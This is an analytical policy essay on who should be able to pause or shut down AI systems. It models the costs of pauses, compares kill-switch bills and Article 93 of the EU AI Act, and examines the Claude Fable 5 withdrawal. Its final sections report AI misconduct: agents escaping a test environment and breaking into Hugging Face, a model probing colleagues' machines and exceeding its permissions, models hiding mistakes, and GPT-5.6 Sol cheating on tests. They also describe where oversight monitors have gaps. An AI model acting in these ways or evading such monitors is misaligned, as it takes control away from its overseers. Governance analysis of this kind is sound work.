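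Other decisions that autumn were also costly. People Matters reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, at what the company called a competitive cost (*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*). InfoCom reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and told reporters the decision was independent of any safety incident (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

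All three decisions concerned models that the public was not using. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost nothing they already had, and the company kept earning money from the models it had already released. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, so releasing a model known to exceed its instructions could have hurt the company more than waiting. The case is good evidence that an executive will delay a product under public scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that one would withdraw a popular product because of an uncertain warning.

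### Who pays for a pause and who pays for a miss

The main objection to leaving the decision with an executive is that the company bears much of the cost of a pause but only a small part of the cost of a missed problem. Its cost ratio is therefore lower than society's:

Company's cost ratio = society's cost ratio × (company's share of the harm from a miss) / (company's share of the harm from a needless pause)

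Suppose a needless pause does $100 million of harm. The company loses $60 million in income, and its users bear the other $40 million. A missed problem does $100 billion of harm, of which the company pays $5 billion in compensation, fines and lost business. The missed problem is then 1,000 times as costly as the needless pause for society, but only about 83 times as costly for the company ($5 billion divided by $60 million). All figures in this example are invented.

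Under the best-k formula, a pause is worthwhile when L ≥ (1 − b) / (b × R), where L is the likelihood ratio of the votes and b is the base rate. With a base rate of 1 per cent, L must reach 0.1 if R is society's ratio and 1.2 if R is the company's. A value below 1 means that the votes are, on balance, evidence of safety. Society would therefore want a pause even after mildly reassuring votes, while the company would wait until the votes indicated danger.

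The company demands 12 times as much evidence in this example because it bears 60 per cent of the harm from a pause but only 5 per cent of the harm from a miss. That ratio does not depend on the base rate or the quality of the evaluators. The next table applies this factor to the original panel of five. The last two columns measure the harm to society over 1,000 reviews, in units of one needless pause.

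| Society's cost ratio (illustration) | Company's cost ratio | Best k for society | Best k for the company | Harm under society's rule | Harm under the company's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 53 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 3 | 3 | 66 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 83 | 2 | 3 | 148 | 588 |
| 10,000 | 833 | 1 | 2 | 437 | 753 |

At a ratio of 100, the conflict of interest causes no harm, because votes come in whole numbers and the company and society would both require three. At 1,000, the company would require one more vote than society would, and expected harm roughly quadruples. An executive who weighs the evidence personally instead of counting votes would show the same bias, but less visibly.

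The gap grows with the size of the disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the company in the example is worth $50 billion and a pause still costs it $60 million, its cost ratio can never exceed 833. It would always want at least two of the five evaluators to agree, even if a miss would cost society $10 trillion and the best rule for society were to pause on a single vote. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, which might be more than many developers could pay.

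Competition further widens the gap between the company's loss from a pause and society's loss. If customers move to a rival during the pause and stay there, the company loses their business, but society loses little because the rival gains it.

A company can also be biased toward acting quickly, because it bears most of the harm when its chatbot embarrasses it without hurting many people. Microsoft's quick withdrawal of its chatbot Tay fits this pattern. Quick action over an embarrassing product is therefore weak evidence that a company would act as quickly on a danger that falls mostly on other people.

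Executives have motives besides profit, such as concern for the public and for their own reputations, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests these can matter. The calculation describes the pressure on executives but doesn't predict what each will do. Still, a rule should also work under a less conscientious chief executive than the present one. OpenAI's board can already reverse a decision, and its members may see the costs more as society does, although they depend on the leadership for much of their information. A stronger arrangement would let either the executive or the board's safety committee order a pause, and require both to agree before the system resumed.

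### Whether a company can bind its executive in advance

A company could also commit to pausing under stated conditions before it knows how much a pause would cost. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once made such a commitment. Under the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

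Version 3.0 changed this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It promises to stay in line with them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, which preserves the executive's power to pause without restoring the obligation to do so.

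In terms of the formula, Anthropic is arguing that a pause by one developer harms society more than it appears to, which lowers society's cost ratio too. This is a serious argument against halting development for months, but a much weaker one against withdrawing one faulty product for a few days, which would hardly change who leads the industry. Every developer can also use this argument, since each may think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

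Two reviews from December 2025 compared what twelve companies had promised. METR's *Common Elements* recorded whether each policy contained conditions for halting a planned deployment or further development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with quotations and reasons for every score. One criterion was whether the company has an executive dedicated to managing risk.

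| Companies | Conditions for halting a planned deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) | Score for a dedicated risk executive (SaferAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Amazon, xAI, Naver | Yes | No | 0% |
| Magic, NVIDIA | No | Yes | 0% |
| Cohere | No | No | 25% |

Nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting a planned deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. METR's category covers cases where a company discovers a dangerous ability before its protections are ready. Promising not to launch a model in that situation doesn't commit the company to withdrawing one that people already use.

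The SaferAI researchers were much less impressed by the policies, giving them overall scores from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so a good part of the shortfall comes from not taking steps that at least one competitor had already taken. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20 per cent against 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

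SaferAI found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several also measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can show that an executive should have paused, which makes it much harder to hold a single decision-maker accountable.

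These scores rate written policies rather than behaviour, and they involve judgement. A company might act quickly in a crisis despite a vague policy, or ignore a precise one. Both reviews predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the table's entries for Anthropic describe commitments that have since changed. OpenAI has since added detailed safety guidelines, but those it published in September 2026 cover one stage of training and exclude deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

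California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. For the company in the example, the maximum fine is a sixtieth of the cost of one needless pause, and a framework full of discretionary phrases is hard to violate. The two leading developers have conceded part of the objection. OpenAI wants common standards so that developers who take more care do not lose ground to those who take less. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

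## The case for a government power to order a stop

Both leading developers want rules that would also bind their competitors, which no company can impose. Supporters of a government stop power add that the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed problem, so someone who answers to the public should be able to order a stop when a company will not.

A company's cost ratio is usually lower than society's, as the last section's example showed. A government does not depend on the system for its income and is accountable to the people a disaster would hurt, so its cost ratio should be closer to society's, though probably not identical. Officials may pause too readily, because an official who allows a disaster may lose her job, while few voters notice the work lost to a needless pause. A government that sees AI as a race against other countries may instead be too reluctant to pause.

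### Why competitors may need an order

As an example with invented figures, suppose two rival developers discover the same flaw in their models. Each expects to lose $50 million in compensation and bad publicity if it leaves its model running. If both pause, each loses only $20 million, because most customers wait. If only one pauses, it loses $300 million, because many customers leave for good, and its rival gains $200 million of new business.

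| Effect on one company (illustration) | Its rival pauses | Its rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | Loses $20 million | Loses $300 million |
| The company keeps running | Gains $150 million | Loses $50 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company is better off keeping its model running. The rival faces the same choice, so both keep their models running and each loses $50 million, although each would have lost only $20 million if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could promise each other to pause, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and competition law may forbid rivals from withholding their products together. A government order solves the problem if it covers both companies. If it covers only one, that company loses $300 million while its rival keeps running a model with the flaw.

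Some executives seem to want this kind of help. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Senators of both parties nevertheless expected no AI bill to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

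The most capable AI models are mostly hosted, and their providers can obey a stop order within hours, as one did in June 2026. The power is still limited, because a state can bind only the companies within its reach. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly says a shutdown power "controls providers, not crime", because criminals can run open or foreign copies of a model that American orders don't cover.

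### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets around the safeguards for a whole range of harmful tasks.

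Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The directive was an export control, which normally keeps sensitive technology from leaving the country. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department issued it.

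Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Simon Willison's script received its first error message just over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, writing that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had so far offered only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic did not think that one narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

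Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. It confirmed that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

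Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic's executives, including its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, negotiated directly with federal agencies while the engineering work was under way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, evaluated both the old and the new safeguards. President Trump, who had earlier called Anthropic a "radical-left, woke company", said afterwards that Amodei had "responded very responsibly".

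On 26 June the government let selected US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access on 1 July.

### Whether the order was a false alarm

The Amazon researchers found a gap in the safeguards, so whether the order was a false alarm depends on how serious the gap was.

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models is the best public evidence that the supposed safeguard failure was not serious. If an attacker could get the same help from several other models, withdrawing Fable 5 protected almost nobody. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so if that report is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly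 failed.

However, most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has a great deal of money at stake. Its descriptions of the finding also changed. On 12 June it wrote only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities, but on 30 June it acknowledged that the model had also written code to exploit one. Anthropic may have learned more in between, but the earlier statement made the finding sound milder.

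The comparison is also limited because it covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Weaker models can find those, but the technique might extract more from a stronger model. To find out, a tester would have to apply it to tasks that the weaker models cannot do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the advanced abilities that set the model apart, but it does not describe any tests on such tasks.

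The public knows little about the government's reasons. The directive was not public, and Anthropic said it cited national security authorities without explaining the threat. Officials may have had intelligence about someone planning to use the technique, or they may have misunderstood an ordinary finding. Amazon had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs. The public evidence suggests a false alarm, but only the government could confirm whether it was one.

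Anthropic, which believes that every safeguard now in use has some narrow weakness, warned that the same standard would halt the whole industry. Suppose, for illustration, that all dangerous models and 95 per cent of harmless ones have at least one narrow bypass. Finding a bypass then multiplies the odds of a serious problem by only 1.05 (1 divided by 0.95). If the base rate is 1 per cent, the chance of a serious problem rises to 1.05 per cent. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause would want to pause at that level of risk, but they would also have wanted to pause before anyone found the bypass, and would want to pause every comparable model. The mere existence of a bypass is therefore weak evidence of a serious problem, and officials needed to know what it allowed people to do.

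More reports of finding no bypass would not have helped either, because one laboratory's demonstration settles that a bypass exists, even if four others failed to find it. Several evaluators could usefully have voted on how severe it was. A second laboratory could have tried the same tasks on other models within days, and Anthropic had a first comparison ready on the evening of the order. The government might reasonably have restricted the model for a weekend while someone checked, but it is harder to see why the restriction had to last 18 days.

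The government also failed to use its main advantage, the power to bind every competitor. GPT-5.5 had the same reported abilities and stayed on sale. If those abilities were dangerous, stopping only Fable 5 left the danger in place, and if they weren't, there was little reason to stop it. The government could defend treating the models differently only if the technique gave access to something in Fable 5 that the other models lacked.

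### Four criteria for judging a bypass

Anthropic concluded that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such reports. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for scoring each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass makes even experts much faster |
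| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known and available online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain and fairly low on breadth. It might score high on the other two criteria, because the company's description suggests the method took little skill to use or rediscover.

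The result depends on how the scores are combined, which the proposal does not specify. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3 and the technique scores 0, 1, 3 and 3, adding gives 7 out of 12, which sounds worrying, but multiplying gives 0. Multiplying makes more sense for capability gain, because a bypass that adds nothing to what attackers can already do causes no extra harm, however easy it is to use.

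With a rule like that, the scale could have changed the decision in June if officials had trusted the score for capability gain. They would have had little reason to trust it if the only evidence came from Anthropic, so CAISI or another outside laboratory would have had to run the comparison. The government would also have needed a threshold for acting, and the proposal contains none for governments. It covers only Anthropic's own response, which for the most severe class of bypass is to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as the company has confirmed the severity. Its example is a bypass that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is very late to start countermeasures. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

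Another drawback of measuring capability gain against existing tools is that the score can fall while the total danger grows. As competitors release stronger models, bypassing any one model's safeguards adds less to what is already available. Ten companies could each show that their model was no worse than the other nine. Safety policies that measure a developer's risk against its rivals have the same problem. A government is better placed than any one developer to judge whether the models as a group have become too dangerous.

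The scale covers only people tricking a model into helping them. A model that acts against its developer's wishes without prompting needs different criteria, and the main American bill deals mostly with that danger.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

European Union law already includes a stop power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026.

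The Commission alone makes the decision. Under the EU treaties, it acts by a majority of its members, although it can delegate administrative measures to one of them. The scientific panel can prompt an inquiry with an alert, but neither the panel nor the national governments have to consent to the decision.

Any request by the Commission must be "necessary and appropriate". To demand measures that reduce a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat this second condition, even though these are the most severe measures. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because it would have to defend the decision in court.

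Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, though in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission must state its exact grounds. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

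For Fable 5, this procedure would have produced written reasons, and probably a slower decision unless the Commission had declared the case urgent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026. The version Lieu posted would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend particular accounts, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use that ability. The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder tools, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

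The Secretary alone decides whether to issue the order, so in k-of-n terms it needs one approval out of one. The Secretary must act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department, and "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Those two officials have a right to advise but cannot veto the order.

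Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
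- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because it allows an order only after an incident. The Secretary may still be able to act early enough against a model that deceives its monitors, since the deception itself counts as an incident, but might have to wait for ten deaths before acting against a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

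The Fable 5 report would probably not have qualified under the bill, because researchers found the bypass, nobody died, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The incident that made the bill famous, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, may not qualify either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems offered to third parties, whereas the agents began their attack during a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

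The bill may also leave a gap for new models. It applies to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power and to companies that earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, a model released this June earned nothing last year, so its developer would be exempt during the months when surprises are most likely. The Secretary could close this gap by rule, since the bill requires annual updates of both definitions.

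The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no outside evaluation. The response must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report to Congress on each order and the determination behind it, but the bill does not require the Secretary to show the company the evidence.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must comply in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order has no expiry date, so a mistaken stop could last until the Secretary withdrew it or the court overturned it, whereas a provisional pause would end automatically.

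A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If it earned $100 million a day from a model, it would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting the model down completely. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court for an order, and that threat would probably matter more to the largest companies than the fine.

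On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its prospects may be better in the next Congress, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their leadership. Moran is one of three co-chairs of a new group of House members that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on its response.

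### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed requiring anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch that the company would control. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*.

As Kennedy describes it, a company can use the switch without any official's approval, and no official can force it to. The company decides when to use the switch and on what evidence, and there is no government order to appeal. The Act would therefore provide the technical means to stop a system but leave the decision to a company executive, whose incentives are the reason for wanting a government power. It would still help when a company wants to stop a system but cannot.

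On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul worried that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and the software doctors use for prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study would take time. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

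| | Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The European Commission | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |
| Whose advice the decider must take | Nobody's, for the request itself | Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Nobody's in government |
| Trigger | A request must be "necessary and appropriate" | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | The company's own judgement |
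| Evidence | The Commission must state its grounds | The Secretary's determination, with no set standard of proof | No government standard |
| Appeal | A hearing, then the EU's courts | A petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | No government order to appeal |
| Latest status | In force for the Commission since August 2026 | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | Fast track blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026, House bill introduced on 24 September |

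### Whether to trust a government with the switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could act fast enough to stop an attack. He thinks they are "far more likely" to use the power wrongly. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies may do only the minimum the government requires instead of competing to be safer.

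The Fable 5 case weakens his first point and strengthens his second. The government cut off a model three days after its release, and Anthropic complied within hours, so speed was not the obstacle. But officials acted on a finding that looks minor, for reasons they did not publish. Reason's article also raises the concern that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The dates count against that, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

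The same critic in Computer Weekly objects that nobody has defined who decides, how fast, or what happens after a false alarm. The Kill Switch Act does define who decides, and it requires companies to act "as soon as practicable". Its remedy for a false alarm is a petition to the official who made the mistake. The critic also worries that criminals could fake an order or seize the switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill gives officials no direct access to developers' computers. A company could therefore check with a second official that an order is real before carrying it out.

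Political motives are harder to guard against. Before the June order, Anthropic had clashed with the administration over military uses of its models and over chip exports, and the president had attacked it by name. This does not prove that the order was retaliation. But when the decision rests with one political appointee, a company cannot tell whether an order against it is retaliation, and the public cannot tell when an official spares a favoured company.

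Requiring the other two officials to consent would make misuse harder. The results below assume that each of the three judges as accurately as the original five evaluators.

| Rule for three officials (illustration) | Real problems missed | False alarms when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One named official decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of the three may order a stop | 0.8% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10% | 2.8% |
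| All three must agree | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three officials to approve does better than relying on one official on both counts, while requiring all three misses about half of the real problems. However, the calculation makes every rule that involves more than one official look better than it is, because it assumes that the officials err independently, when all three serve the same president and may read the same briefing. An approver from outside the administration, such as a judge or an independent commission, would protect better against political misuse but might have less technical knowledge.

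Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe deployments. It objected to the June order on the grounds that such a power should rest on a statute and follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test them before release. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have the authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

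The June order shows that the American government can already stop a model, at least when it can treat access by foreigners as an export. A statute would mainly add limits, and the Kill Switch Act adds too few. As drafted, it would let the Secretary send a company a letter that, like the one Anthropic received, gives no specific details of the concern. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to give the company written grounds, as the Commission must, and by making each order expire unless a second official confirms it. These changes would delay the first stop by, at most, the time it takes to write the grounds.

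## How often warnings about AI systems are wrong

The four positions disagree first about how far to trust a warning. The error rates in the earlier examples were invented, and measured rates are scarce because counting errors requires knowing which cases were dangerous. Testers know this when they stage an attack or replay an old incident. In live use, they have to compare the warning with what other people noticed, or wait to see whether harm follows.

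### Automated monitors of live use

A monitor is software that reads what an AI system is doing and flags suspicious sessions. In 2026, OpenAI released figures for the monitor that watches its employees' AI coding agents. The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the most serious kind. Even if all those moderate alerts had been false, the false alarm rate at that level would have been at most roughly one in 10,000 sessions.

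The miss rate is much harder to measure. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and it also found problems they had not reported. But that 100 per cent hit rate covers only failures obvious enough for a busy programmer to notice and report. The comparison leaves out any failure that both the programmer and the monitor missed.

Developers can test misuse monitors by staging attacks themselves, so they know what the monitors should flag. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests using internal safety teams, outside attackers and bounties for finding weaknesses. In Google DeepMind's tests of detectors for hacking requests, known attacks still succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time with every method, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026. Anthropic reported a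 miss rate below 1 per cent for the classifier it trained after the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5. Both figures are for attacks the developers had seen before, and the miss rate for new ones is probably higher.

Some published percentages measure how often a monitor raises a warning, not how often it is wrong. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports on the summaries that models write for themselves to continue a long task. During training, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 per cent of those from GPT-6 Astra. The false-alarm rate for Astra could be anywhere from zero, if every detection was correct, to about 0.27 per cent, if every detection was false. The figures also don't show how much the monitor missed, so Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may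 have caught less of what it did.

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI published those figures with reports on six incidents, and cautioned that the reports do not reflect how often such behaviour occurs. Two of the incidents came to light 10 and 22 days after they happened. A discovery that late may help the developer fix the model, but it counts as a missed detection when the decision is about an emergency pause.

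### OpenAI's monitor for long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it did things that the company's existing tests had not captured. It once posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the steps in a session together, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm is false.

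OpenAI then reran "a small set" of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company describes everything they missed as low-severity. In one miss, the model started a second session with wider permissions than it needed. In another, without good reason, it explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines. In the third, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before doing any damage. "Low-severity" fairly describes the harm that resulted, but it is less convincing as a description of the harm the model risked.

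OpenAI's account doesn't say how many reruns it did or how many actions the monitor caught or missed, so outsiders can't calculate a hit rate from it. Reruns also don't reproduce the original exactly, and the model may not have repeated every action the monitor was meant to catch. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate either, though it made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. The company saw no serious circumvention for several weeks after restoring limited access, but it might not have noticed any that the monitor missed. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praises the company for pausing and publishing the details, but rejects monitoring as a lasting answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions and are getting better at it.

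By October OpenAI had expanded its monitoring to four layers. The first consists of lightweight detectors that OpenAI designed to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. To look for misses, OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of what these detectors don't flag to the next layer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes other checks on the monitors, including simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic.

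One check was a replay of the July attack on Hugging Face. The new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their closed test environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this replay itself and nobody has published an independent validation, as the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI points out. The replay also covered only one incident, which OpenAI already knew well. In September the monitors caught a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

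During the original attack, OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the evaluations in which the trouble began. A monitor's measured hit rate excludes sessions it does not monitor. If it catches 90 per cent of the problems in the sessions it monitors but covers only 80 per cent of sessions, and problems are equally common in the rest, it catches only 72 per cent of all problems (0.9 × 0.8).

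### Capability and behaviour tests

Tests before or after release produce a different kind of warning, because they estimate what a model can do rather than what it has done. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

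| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks, is about 24 times the lowest. A rule that restricted any model with a time horizon above 50 hours would have restricted this one under two of the scoring methods, but not under the standard one. Neither extreme is clearly right. Scoring an attempt that involved cheating as a failure can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, but scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

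METR (2026) considered none of the three estimates robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That judgement may well be correct, but calculating a false-alarm or miss rate for such tests would require knowing the model's true ability, which the test was supposed to establish.

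Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of this in their joint study of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, which cast doubt on the study's results. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. AI Productivity, a secondary source, reports that in 10 per cent of cases under standard testing, GPT-5 judged that it was being evaluated, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-5.1, and that the rates were lower in tests built from real use. Those models are now old, and the percentages exclude cases where a model recognised the test but did not express it.

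Tests can miss problems if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, but they can also exaggerate them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests seem more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a particular one will misbehave.

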